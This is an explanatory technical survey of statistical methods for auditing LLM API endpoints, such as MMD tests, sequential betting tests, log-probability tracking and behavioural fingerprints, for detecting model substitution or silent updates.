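### False alarms add up

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one test can be far too high for regular monitoring. If an evaluator runs a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate and the model never changes, the test will raise about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is about 79%.

When real changes are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test is fairly powerful. Suppose a real change occurs in 2% of weeks, and a weekly test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 weeks, we would expect:

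| | Weeks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | 20 | 16 |
| No change | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 |

About a quarter of the alarms (16 of 65) are correct. The proportion depends heavily on how often the model changes. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat had ten releases in nineteen months, so roughly one week in eight contained a new version. With changes that frequent, about two thirds of the same test's alarms would be correct. The proportion would be much lower for a snapshot that the provider almost never changes.

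The evaluator can repeat the test after an alarm and report a change only if the second test agrees. If the two tests are independent, the second confirms about 13 of the 16 correct alarms and only two or three of the 49 false ones, so about 84% of the confirmed alarms are correct. However, overall power falls from 80% to 64%. The second test should run at a different time, because a busy server could cause both tests to fail. But if the delay is too long, a temporary change might be over, as with the four days when GPT-4o was overly flattering.

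Another option is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 52 weekly tests and a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm in a year, each test gets a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. A change that the original test detected 80% of the time then triggers an alarm about 31% of the time in any one week. Raising that back to 80% takes about 2.2 times as many questions. Later tests may still detect a lasting change, but a brief one may end before the next test.

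*Ventor-QTest* uses the Holm correction when it tests several endpoints at once. This method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With seven endpoints and a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the thresholds are 5%/7 for the smallest p-value, 5%/6 for the next and so on. The method stops at the first p-value above its threshold and reports a change only for the endpoints before it. Holm limits false alarms as strictly as Bonferroni and can detect more changes. But it needs all the results before it starts, so it suits a one-off comparison of many endpoints better than weekly monitoring.

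### Tests that allow constant checking

Checking the results after every answer and stopping at the first sign of change causes many false alarms with an ordinary significance test. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a common way of monitoring a model that grades other models' answers. After every new observation, a test at the 5% significance level compared the grading model's recent marks with human marks. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

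Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks. One type works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose the tested model refused 90% of dangerous requests, and the evaluator wants to detect a fall to 80%. The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and updates it after each request to the public endpoint:

- If the model refuses, multiply the money by 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89.
- If the model complies, multiply it by 0.20/0.10, or 2.

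If the refusal rate is still 90%, the money doesn't grow on average, because 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 is about 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every request and raise an alarm at $20, and the false-alarm rate will stay at or below 5% however long the monitoring continues. If the refusal rate has fallen to 80%, reaching $20 takes roughly 75 requests on average.

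This bet takes much longer to detect a smaller change, needing more than 800 requests on average to raise an alarm if the refusal rate has fallen only to 85%. Li's method instead uses earlier results to choose the size of each bet, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess the size of the change in advance.

The guarantee also assumes that the evaluator knows the original refusal rate. If the reference sample suggested 90% but the true rate was 89%, the money would grow slowly on average even with an unchanged model, and the false-alarm rate could exceed 5%. In one part of the method, Li allows for such errors by setting the baseline 0.05 below the measured average (on a scale from 0 to 1). Classical methods often require the exact distribution of results from before the change, so *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) compares each new observation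 with a calibration set instead.

Every threshold is a compromise between false alarms and delay, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) considers replacing the strict threshold, $20 in our example, with one set from calibration data. The calibrated threshold can detect more changes, but an unlucky calibration sample may cause more false alarms than intended.

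After 200 requests to an unchanged model, the evaluator in our example would typically have less than a tenth of a cent left, so the money would take much longer to reach $20 after a real change. Starting again with $1 each month avoids this, but creates twelve chances a year for a false alarm. Raising the threshold to $240 keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%, and detecting a fall to 80% then takes about 130 requests on average.

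An alarm can reflect a real change in the grader rather than in the model being tested. If the grader is another company's model, used through an API, an update to it can change the scores. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of answers with human marks and has the grader mark them again at regular intervals. Because the answers never change, a lasting shift in their marks points to the grader. Li's method correctly attributed the shift to the grader in all 60 runs with an updated grader.

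## How do statistical tests compare whole answers?

Statistical tests on whole answers compare how often the two models produce each kind of text. They cover most of what scores leave out, such as wording, length and the order of steps, and they avoid the problem of too many false alarms that comes with checking for identical text.

The choice of test depends on whether the evaluator has saved answers from the tested model or can run the model itself. An evaluator with saved answers can compare them with the endpoint's answers. Other tests require running the claimed model to calculate how probable the endpoint's answers are under it. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but an outside evaluator normally can't do it with a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, because the company keeps the weights. The company could calculate the probabilities itself, but the evaluator would then have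 to trust the company it is checking.

### Comparing two sets of saved answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. It uses a sample from each model to estimate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. The squared distance is:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two answers from the tested model, and y and y′ are two answers from the public endpoint. E means the average over all such pairs. The kernel, k, measures how similar two answers are. If both samples come from the same model, answers from different samples are as similar as answers from the same sample, so the terms cancel except for chance variation. If the models differ, answers from the same sample tend to be more similar than answers from different samples, so the result is positive.

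Gao and colleagues had the most success with a kernel based on the Hamming distance. This kernel counts the positions where two answers have the same token. Suppose each letter is a token, the tested model's four answers to a prompt are CAT, CAT, CAR and CAN, and the endpoint's four are COT, COT, COD and COG. Two answers from the tested model match in 2.167 positions on average, and so do two from the endpoint. An answer from the tested model and an answer from the endpoint match in 1.25 positions on average. The squared MMD is 2.167 + 2.167 − 2 × 1.25, or about 1.83.

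A permutation test checks whether a distance of 1.83 is more than chance would produce. If the endpoint still serves the tested model, it doesn't matter which four answers came from which source, so the evaluator can mix the eight answers, divide them into two groups of four and calculate the distance again. There are 70 ways to do this. Only two give a distance as high as 1.83, the original division and the same division with the groups swapped. The p-value is 2/70, or about 2.9%, so the evaluator would report a change at the 5% level. With hundreds of answers there are too many divisions to try, so a computer tries a random selection of them.

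With more than one prompt, the permutation test compares only answers to the same prompt and then combines the results. It needs no further access to the tested model, so it suits an evaluator whose access ended at the release.

The Hamming kernel misses some differences because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "red car" half the time and "blue van" the other half, while another answers "red van" or "blue car" equally often. Each word appears at each position as often in one model as in the other, so the distance is zero, even though the models never give the same answer. The kernel can also exaggerate trivial differences. If an endpoint adds one extra token at the start of every answer, all the later tokens shift by one position and few match.

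### How much the test can detect

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on open-weight models that they ran themselves. Each set of 25 prompts asked a model to continue Wikipedia passages, and the test compared the first 50 tokens of the answers. The altered models had lower numerical precision or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. With about 10 answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared and a 5% false-alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%.

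The test's power varied greatly between models. It detected an 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B every time, but an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate. Replacing the model entirely was easier to detect. The test caught every replacement from a different model family and 53% to 100% of replacements within the Llama family, depending on the pair.

Collecting more answers makes the test more powerful. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, going from 10 to 50 answers per prompt raised the power to detect an 8-bit Llama-3 8B from 30% to 96%. Using more prompts with the same number of answers to each also raised it. A stricter kernel that counted only identical answers was almost useless on the Wikipedia task, because long answers are rarely identical even when they come from the same model.

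In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test to check 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint's answers with those from the weights Meta had released, and found a difference at 11 endpoints: all four at Amazon, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Each audit cost less than $1. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and say they did not share the work with any of the providers before publication.

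A difference in the text doesn't show that a model has become worse. The full-precision Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of a set of programming problems. The test flagged both Fireworks' version, which solved 68%, and Perplexity's, which solved 6%. The estimated distance gives some idea of how serious a deviation is. For example, on the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

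Passing the test was also weak evidence in some cases. Under the audit's stricter rules, the test had only about 12% power to detect an 8-bit Llama-3.1 8B, so an endpoint serving that lower-precision version could still pass.

### Allowing for several honest configurations

The audit used stricter rules partly because a provider could honestly run a Llama model at either full or 16-bit precision. The null hypothesis was therefore composite, meaning that it allowed for several possibilities: the endpoint could match either configuration. Gao and colleagues tested each endpoint against both and counted a difference only if both tests found one. This lowers the power, but it keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit because an honest endpoint can be flagged only if the test against its own configuration finds a difference.

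An evaluator of a closed model can use the same rule with saved answers. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference sample can come from the API at an earlier date. To allow for differences in server load, the evaluator could collect one reference sample from the release candidate on a weekday and another at the weekend. The evaluator would then report a change only if the public model's answers differ from both.

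The test is very sensitive to settings. When Gao and colleagues changed the temperature from 1 to 0.5 without changing the weights, the test detected a difference every time. But the evaluator doesn't need to control the temperature as long as the provider keeps it constant, so the test can work on GPT-6 Astra, whose customers can't set the temperature.

At about 10 cents per answer, the price in the earlier example for GPT-6 Astra, 250 answers would cost about $26. Single-token probes can cost even less, but they show little about how the model's longer answers have changed.

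### Ranking one answer among a hundred

An evaluator who has the claimed model's weights can make do with one answer per prompt from the endpoint. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed such a test for open-weight models. It works as follows:

1. Send a prompt once to the endpoint and 100 times to a trusted local copy of the model.
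2. Use the local copy to give each of the 101 answers a score.
3. Calculate the share of local answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat this for 100 prompts and check whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution. It is as likely to score below most of the local answers as above most of them, so the shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most of the shares are close to 1, the endpoint tends to write answers that the local model would rarely write.

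An answer's score is the average log-rank of its tokens. A token has rank 1 if it is the most likely next token under the local model, rank 2 if it is the second most likely, and so on. If an answer has three tokens with ranks 1, 1 and 3, the logarithms of the ranks are 0, 0 and 1.10, so the score is about 0.37. Zhu and colleagues compared five possible scores, including the log probability of the answer, and found that log-rank best separated the answers of different models.

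The Cramér–von Mises test then measures how far the shares are from an even spread. It sorts them from lowest to highest and compares each with its expected position:

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the share in position i after sorting. With four prompts, the expected positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to these and give a result of 0.02. Shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the usual 5% threshold of about 0.46.

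Zhu and colleagues used conversations between real users and ChatGPT as prompts, partly because ordinary questions are harder for a provider to recognise as a test. They also examined partial substitution, in which a provider uses another model for only a share of requests. For each kind of substitute, they varied this share from 0 to 100% and averaged the power over that range. A test that could not detect substitution would still average about 0.05 because of false alarms.

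| What the provider served instead | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version of the same model | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit version of the same model | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Same model with a hidden prompt to break its safeguards | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Both tests detected the hidden prompts well but were close to useless against the 8-bit versions. The rank-based test did somewhat better overall when each test used 100 answers from the endpoint. However, Zhu and colleagues gave the MMD test ten prompts with ten answers each, while Gao and colleagues had used 25 prompts. The MMD test becomes more powerful with more prompts, so the comparison probably understates its power.

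A check of live providers showed that scoring text under a model can make a test less sensitive to formatting. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of Mistral 7B's answers, which moved every later character by one position. The MMD test reported a difference in all trials, while the rank-based test, which scores text under a model, did so in only 19%. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test reported a difference in 21% of trials. An evaluator who compares text position by position should first remove trivial formatting differences.

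### Counting improbable answers

Providers can serve the right model in many more configurations than the two Gao and colleagues allowed for. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method meant to allow for this variety and still detect partial substitution. Like the rank-based test, the method requires the claimed model's weights.

The method is based on the idea that a change of settings shifts all the answers in a batch, while partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and adds a few odd ones. It therefore adjusts for the overall shift and counts the answers that still look odd.

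The method measures how odd an answer is using surprisal, which is a token's log probability with the sign reversed. For example, a token with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.30. The method takes each token's surprisal and subtracts the claimed model's average surprisal at that point. It then adds up the differences and divides the total by its standard deviation. The result is a standardised score, z, which is around 0 for a typical answer from the claimed model.

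For example, suppose that at each of ten steps the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible tokens. The average surprisal per step is about 0.90. If an answer uses the least likely token six times and the most likely token four times, its total surprisal is about 6.9 above the expected total. The standard deviation for ten steps is about 1.8, so the score is about 3.9. The claimed model would rarely write this answer.

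These scores depend on the temperature, which the evaluator may not know. The method tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and chooses the one at which the scores for the whole batch add up to nearly zero. This fitted temperature also partly compensates for other settings, such as a repetition penalty. The method then counts the answers that still score above 3.

To set a threshold for such answers, the evaluator runs the claimed model locally in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and levels of precision. For each configuration, the evaluator simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the count that only 5% of the audits exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold. In the experiments, it was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

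Without the temperature adjustment, the threshold had to cover every legitimate temperature at once, and the power fell to zero in three of the four main tests. The method also needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. When Mei and colleagues used only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, the power in one test with long answers fell from 69% to 8%. The few log probabilities that some APIs return would therefore be a poor substitute for the weights.

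### Results and weaknesses of API-TAIL

Mei and colleagues tested their method on 26 endpoints that they considered honest. Of these, 17 served Qwen3.8-27B and nine served Gemma-4-31B-it, both open-weight models. They requested short answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and longer answers of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings. To simulate substitution, they mixed answers from a real API serving another model with answers from their own copy of the claimed model.

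The main substitutes were Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper model from the same family. The table shows the power when the substitute wrote 10% of the answers. The false-alarm rates are for audits with 200 requests.

| Claimed model and answers | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
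| Qwen, short | 33% | 62% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, long | 69% | 93% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, short | 89% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gemma, long | 100% | 100% | 6.9% |

At 10% substitution, only about 20 of 200 answers come from the other model. In the test with short Qwen answers, at least eight answers had to score above 3 to raise an alarm. The previous release's answers are much like the current one's, so few of them score that high. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which comes from another company, was much easier to detect, with a power of almost 100% in all four tests.

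The method failed in one case, when Qwen3.6-27B came from the developer's own platform and gave long answers. Power never rose above 7%, even with 25% substitution and 400 requests. The method usually detected the same release when another provider served it, so the way a substitute is served can hide it. This is a serious weakness for an evaluator, because an older version from the same developer is one of the most plausible substitutes.

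Mei and colleagues also gave the two older tests, the rank-based test and the MMD test, thresholds that allowed for the same range of legitimate configurations. Both tests had zero power with short answers, 200 requests and 10% substitution. In a separate trial on Qwen, with ten answers per prompt as in the original design, the MMD test detected nothing at substitution rates of up to 25%. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the MMD test nearly always flags a change in temperature. If the threshold is high enough to allow for such changes, the test also misses a small share of answers from another model.

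The older tests can still be useful for comparing a release candidate with the public model. If the evaluator tested the candidate through the developer's API and can use the same settings after release, the null hypothesis can be much narrower. The evaluator may also be more worried about a complete replacement of the model, which the MMD test usually detects.

TokenRhythm Technologies, which developed API-TAIL, also ran this evaluation. Its researchers chose the legitimate configurations and adapted the competing tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. They fixed the configurations and thresholds before scoring any answers from the APIs. But they couldn't observe what the 26 endpoints were running, so they judged them honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check of whether the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting.

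The list of legitimate configurations is also easy to get wrong. When the researchers removed repetition and presence penalties from the list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. Another endpoint, whose provider openly adds its own system prompt, triggered an alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An alarm therefore means the endpoint behaves unlike any configuration on the list, which may or may not be because the model was substituted.

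### Recognising a model from an agent's actions

Sometimes an evaluator can reach a model only through a coding agent, a product that reads files, edits code and runs tests. The agent's harness, the software around the model, adds instructions and controls which tools the model can use, so the text the agent produces depends on both the model and the harness. But the evaluator can see the agent's actions as well as its final answer.

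Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, use these actions to build a behavioural fingerprint, a compact record that allows an evaluator to recognise a model later. Their method, LIDAR, gives the agent three small programming tasks in two versions each:

| Task | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a function that handles blank text incorrectly | No instruction to run tests | The agent must run the tests and report the result |
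| Run the tests, then fix a function that recognises even numbers | The tests run normally | The first run fails with a temporary error |
| Convert usernames to lower case without changing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test wrongly requires capital letters to stay |

LIDAR treats the six runs as one sample and turns each sample into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent ran a test after its last edit, and whether it retried immediately after the temporary error or first looked for the cause. Some measurements describe a single run, and others are averages or measures of variation across all six. LIDAR then finds the known model whose reference samples are most similar to this one, allowing for how much each model normally varies.

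Agents can differ in these ways even when they write the same correct code. In three recorded runs of the first task, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and finished, Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it, and MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests.

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in three open-source harnesses. They collected 15 reference samples, or 90 runs, for each model in each harness. When the list of candidates always included the true model, LIDAR identified it from a single sample 91% of the time in OpenCode, 99% in OpenHands and 96% in mini-swe-agent. A random guess would be right about 4% of the time. An MMD test adapted for this task was right 67% to 81% of the time, and LLMmap, the tool used in the shadow API audit, was right 45% to 57% of the time.

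The endpoint may be serving a model that isn't on the list of known models. The researchers therefore put 16 models on the list, used four others to teach LIDAR to recognize unknown models, and kept the last four for the final test. LIDAR wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of the samples from those last four as coming from a known model. It accepted and correctly identified 71% to 76% of the samples from models on the list.

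An evaluator who treated any other result as a mismatch would therefore raise a false alarm on about a quarter of the samples from an honest endpoint. If the errors are independent, repeating the tasks to collect five samples and requiring at least three correct identifications would reduce the false-alarm rate to about 13%. This would take 30 runs, and the rate would still be too high for regular monitoring.

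LIDAR is useful when the evaluator can't send prompts directly to the model, and it measures behaviour that matters to people who use coding agents. If a new version stops checking its work, for example, customers may want to know even if its fixes still pass the tests. The method doesn't need the model's weights, so it can work on closed models if the evaluator records enough runs before the release. But the 24 models were all separate products, and two checkpoints of one model would probably be harder to tell apart.

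The method also requires the evaluator to run a known harness on their own computer. Wang and colleagues did not test agents whose harness is hidden on the provider's servers, or agents that use several models for different steps.

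## How can a few tokens reveal a change?

A change to a model's weights usually shifts the probability of almost every token slightly, including the first token of its answer to a trivial prompt. An evaluator can often detect such a shift from a few tokens, even when it is far too small to affect a benchmark score.

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to the correct letter in a multiple-choice question, and an update lowers this to 68%. At temperature 0, the model still picks the correct letter, so a benchmark records no change. At temperature 1, an evaluator would need about 8,400 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, by the sample-size formula used earlier. But if the API returns log probabilities, the evaluator can see the value fall from −0.357 to −0.386. If numerical noise gives each reading a standard deviation of 0.02, eight readings from each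 version are enough.

### Tracking log probabilities

The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the single letter "x" as its prompt and requests one token in return. It compares two versions of a model as follows:

1. Send "x" several times to each version and record the log probabilities that the API returns, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
2. Average each token's log probability over all the requests to that version. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
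3. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two versions' averages, then average these differences over all the tokens.
4. Apply a permutation test to the result.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in the tested version and 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10 in the public one. Their log probabilities differ by 0.034, 0.065 and 0, an average of 0.033.

The prompt doesn't need to be related to the change, because fine-tuning on one subject alters weights throughout the model and so affects answers on other subjects. The researchers tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, performed only about 1% better than the single-letter prompt "x".

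The researchers created a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it, adding random noise to its weights, or setting some weights to zero. Each type of change comes in many sizes. Fine-tuning, for example, ranges from 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. They applied TinyChange to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and mixed their prompts with other traffic to create realistic numerical noise.

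They compared log-probability tracking with the MMD test of Gao and colleagues and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that a test of a changed model gives a larger difference than a test of an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

| | Log-probability tracking | Algebra questions | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
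| AUC over all changes | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.670 |
| Smallest share of weights removed that the method detected reliably | 1/1,024 or less | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Yearly cost of hourly sampling, at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $332 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two AUCs overlap widely, so the advantage in overall accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain. The difference in cost is much clearer. However, $0.14 a year covers only one request an hour, and each test in the experiment used ten from each version. Ten requests an hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

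Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was much less sensitive to LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small set of added numbers while leaving the original weights alone. In one of the models, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps changed them about as much as one ordinary step. All the steps used a very low learning rate, so a provider's real LoRA update might be easier to detect.

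In the live monitoring described earlier, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure service accounted for three of them, or about one per endpoint every four years. The other seven providers, which mostly serve open-weight models, had about one per endpoint per year. The researchers found none on OpenAI's own API, including for the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025. The many system_fingerprint values that Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded for this snapshot may therefore reflect changes that had little effect on its output, although the two studies covered different periods.

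No provider has confirmed any of the 37 changes. When the researchers asked four providers about early alarms, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. At least one alarm may have been trivial, because the names of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. This probably reflects a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens.

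Some changes don't affect the first token. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which would leave the first token's probabilities unchanged. A new classifier that blocks only dangerous requests wouldn't change the response to "x" either.

### Inputs on the border between two answers

Many APIs don't return log probabilities, but an evaluator can get similar sensitivity from text alone by choosing the right prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by many of the same researchers, describes a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first output token.

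Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and a tiny update changes this to 50.5% and 49.5%. At temperature 1, the change is very hard to detect. But at a temperature of 0.01, which raises each probability to the power of 100, the first token's share becomes 88.1%. The table also includes a prompt where one token is the clear favourite, and an update of the same strength raises its probability from 88.1% to 88.3%.

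| Temperature | Tied tokens: share of the first, before and after | Answers needed from each version | Clear favourite: share before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% and 50.5% | about 157,000 | 88.1% and 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% and 55.0% | about 1,570 | 100% and 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% and 88.1% | about 19 | 100% and 100% |

The same formula as before gives about 376,000 as the number of answers needed for the clear favourite at temperature 1. At the lower temperatures, the model practically always gives the favourite, both before and after the update, so no realistic number of answers would reveal the change.

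The researchers prove that this pattern holds in general. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any direction of weight change if the top tokens are tied, but falls to zero if one token is ahead. They call this a phase transition.

In theory, exact ties almost never happen, but rounding makes them fairly common, and numerical noise then determines which token ranks first. B3IT finds border inputs by sending many short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. On most of the live endpoints in the study, it needed fewer than 1,500 requests per border input.

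The evaluator then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs. Each later check collects three new answers per input and measures how far each token's share of the answers has moved. An unchanged model with two evenly tied tokens will give the same token three times in a row 25% of the time, so a repeated token on one input is weak evidence of a change. It will do this on all five inputs only about 0.1% of the time. This calculation treats the answers as independent, so an evaluator should calibrate the alarm on the tested model.

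On TinyChange, this time with nine open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next best method that uses only text, the MMD test at temperature 0, reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

The researchers then monitored 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer 14-billion-parameter model. That was a complete replacement, so it doesn't show whether B3IT can detect small updates on a live service.

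Border inputs are specific to one version of a model. A border input for one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model. For the same model at two providers, the odds were 2.4 times as high. This suggests that many prompts stop being border inputs when only the serving software or hardware changes. An evaluator who finds border inputs on a release candidate may therefore get an alarm when the same weights move to the public servers.

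### Favourite numbers and colours

A model's answers to trivial questions can also identify it. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models to name things such as a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or a random city. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When Bruckner asked each model for a number 30 times in English, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and GPT-4o answered 42, 37 or 57.

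Ten such questions in four languages make 40 probes. Bruckner asked most models each question 30 times at temperature 1, and expensive ones 15 times. The whole study took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

To compare two models, Bruckner calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each probe:

JSD = ½ × the sum of p log₂(p/m) + ½ × the sum of q log₂(q/m)

Here p and q are the shares of one answer in the two models, and m is the average of p and q. Each sum runs over all the answers. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no answers in common. Suppose one model answers 42 80% of the time and 37 otherwise, while another gives each number half the time. The averages are 0.65 and 0.35, and the divergence is about 0.073. That would be weak evidence of a difference, because the median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of one model's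 answers and 0.489 between different models.

The next table shows how the method's accuracy depends on the number of probes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the method rejects the right model as often as it accepts a wrong one.

| Probes | Requests, at 15 per probe | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
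| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first eight probes. Even with all 40, the false-alarm rate is 7.3%, which is too high for daily monitoring. These figures also come from tests of telling different products apart, and an update to one model could easily leave the numbers it picks most often unchanged.

The method is less accurate when the reference and test answers come from different hosts, with an AUC of 0.880, compared with 0.971 when they come from the same mix of hosts. In 10 of 34 comparisons of one model at two hosts, the distance was larger than that between the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. One of those ten, GPT-4 at Azure and at OpenAI, had a distance of 0.392, which is below the median of 0.463 between different models, averaged over the probes. Bruckner therefore overstates the result in describing these hosts as differing more than two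 distinct models typically do.

### Answers to obscure facts

An evaluator who wants to ignore differences between hosts can test what the model knows. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of an uncommon chemical. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary between attempts. A model answers some questions between these extremes the same way every time, while other models often answer them differently. The answer can be wrong, since the evaluator only checks whether the model repeats it.

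The model being fingerprinted generates the questions. The evaluator asks each one several times with different settings and keeps it only if the answers agree, for example within 3°C for a boiling point. The evaluator can also drop questions that a small model answers the same way. The evaluator then asks the remaining questions again to measure how often the model's new answers differ from its stored ones. An endpoint fails if its answers differ from the stored ones significantly more often than the upper limit of that rate.

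For GPT-5.4, this process produced 317 questions, and the model's answers differed between runs on 1.6% of them. The 99% upper limit for this rate is about 4.1%, so an endpoint that gave 317 valid answers would fail with 20 or more mismatches. Other models usually differ by far more. In a separate comparison, four models failed to reproduce between 21% and 56% of each other's answers.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on 16 commercial endpoints, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It detected all 155 substitutions of a model in the same or a lower price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the right model. It missed 13 of 85 substitutions of a model in a higher price class, because a stronger model often knows the facts that a weaker one does. In September 2026, the researchers made new question sets for 28 endpoints, including GPT-6 Astra, and again had no false alarms.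 Zero false alarms in 44 tests is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

The method also tolerated changes that trigger false alarms in more sensitive tests. When the researchers added system prompts or retrieved documents to five of the models, or raised their temperature, it gave no false alarms in 30 trials, while the MMD test gave 29. In simulations where a different model handled only some of the requests, the method had a 95% chance of detecting that model once its share reached between 15% and 55%, depending on the pair of models.

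This stability is a drawback for an evaluator who worries about small updates. New refusal training could leave a model's knowledge of boiling points unchanged, so Fang and colleagues' method might not detect it. The questions are better for checking that an endpoint serves the right model than for checking that the model hasn't changed since the test.

### When the temperature is unknown

A reseller or an app may hide its sampling settings, so differences in its text are hard to interpret. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 checkpoints and found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers about as much as replacing the model with another from the same family.

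The DistDNA method stores several fingerprints of each known model, made with different temperatures and values of top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. It uses 20 prompts and four full answers to each, which is more text than the other methods in this section need. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. DistDNA then calculates the MMD for each prompt and chooses the known model with the closest stored fingerprint.

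With 115 checkpoints to choose from, DistDNA was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the best earlier method. Hu and colleagues report a relative improvement of 10.36%, which is a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Training a classifier on the stored fingerprints raised DistDNA's accuracy to 89.9%. In an earlier experiment with 30 checkpoints and a classifier, using eight fingerprints per model instead of one raised the accuracy from 82.2% to 99.0%.

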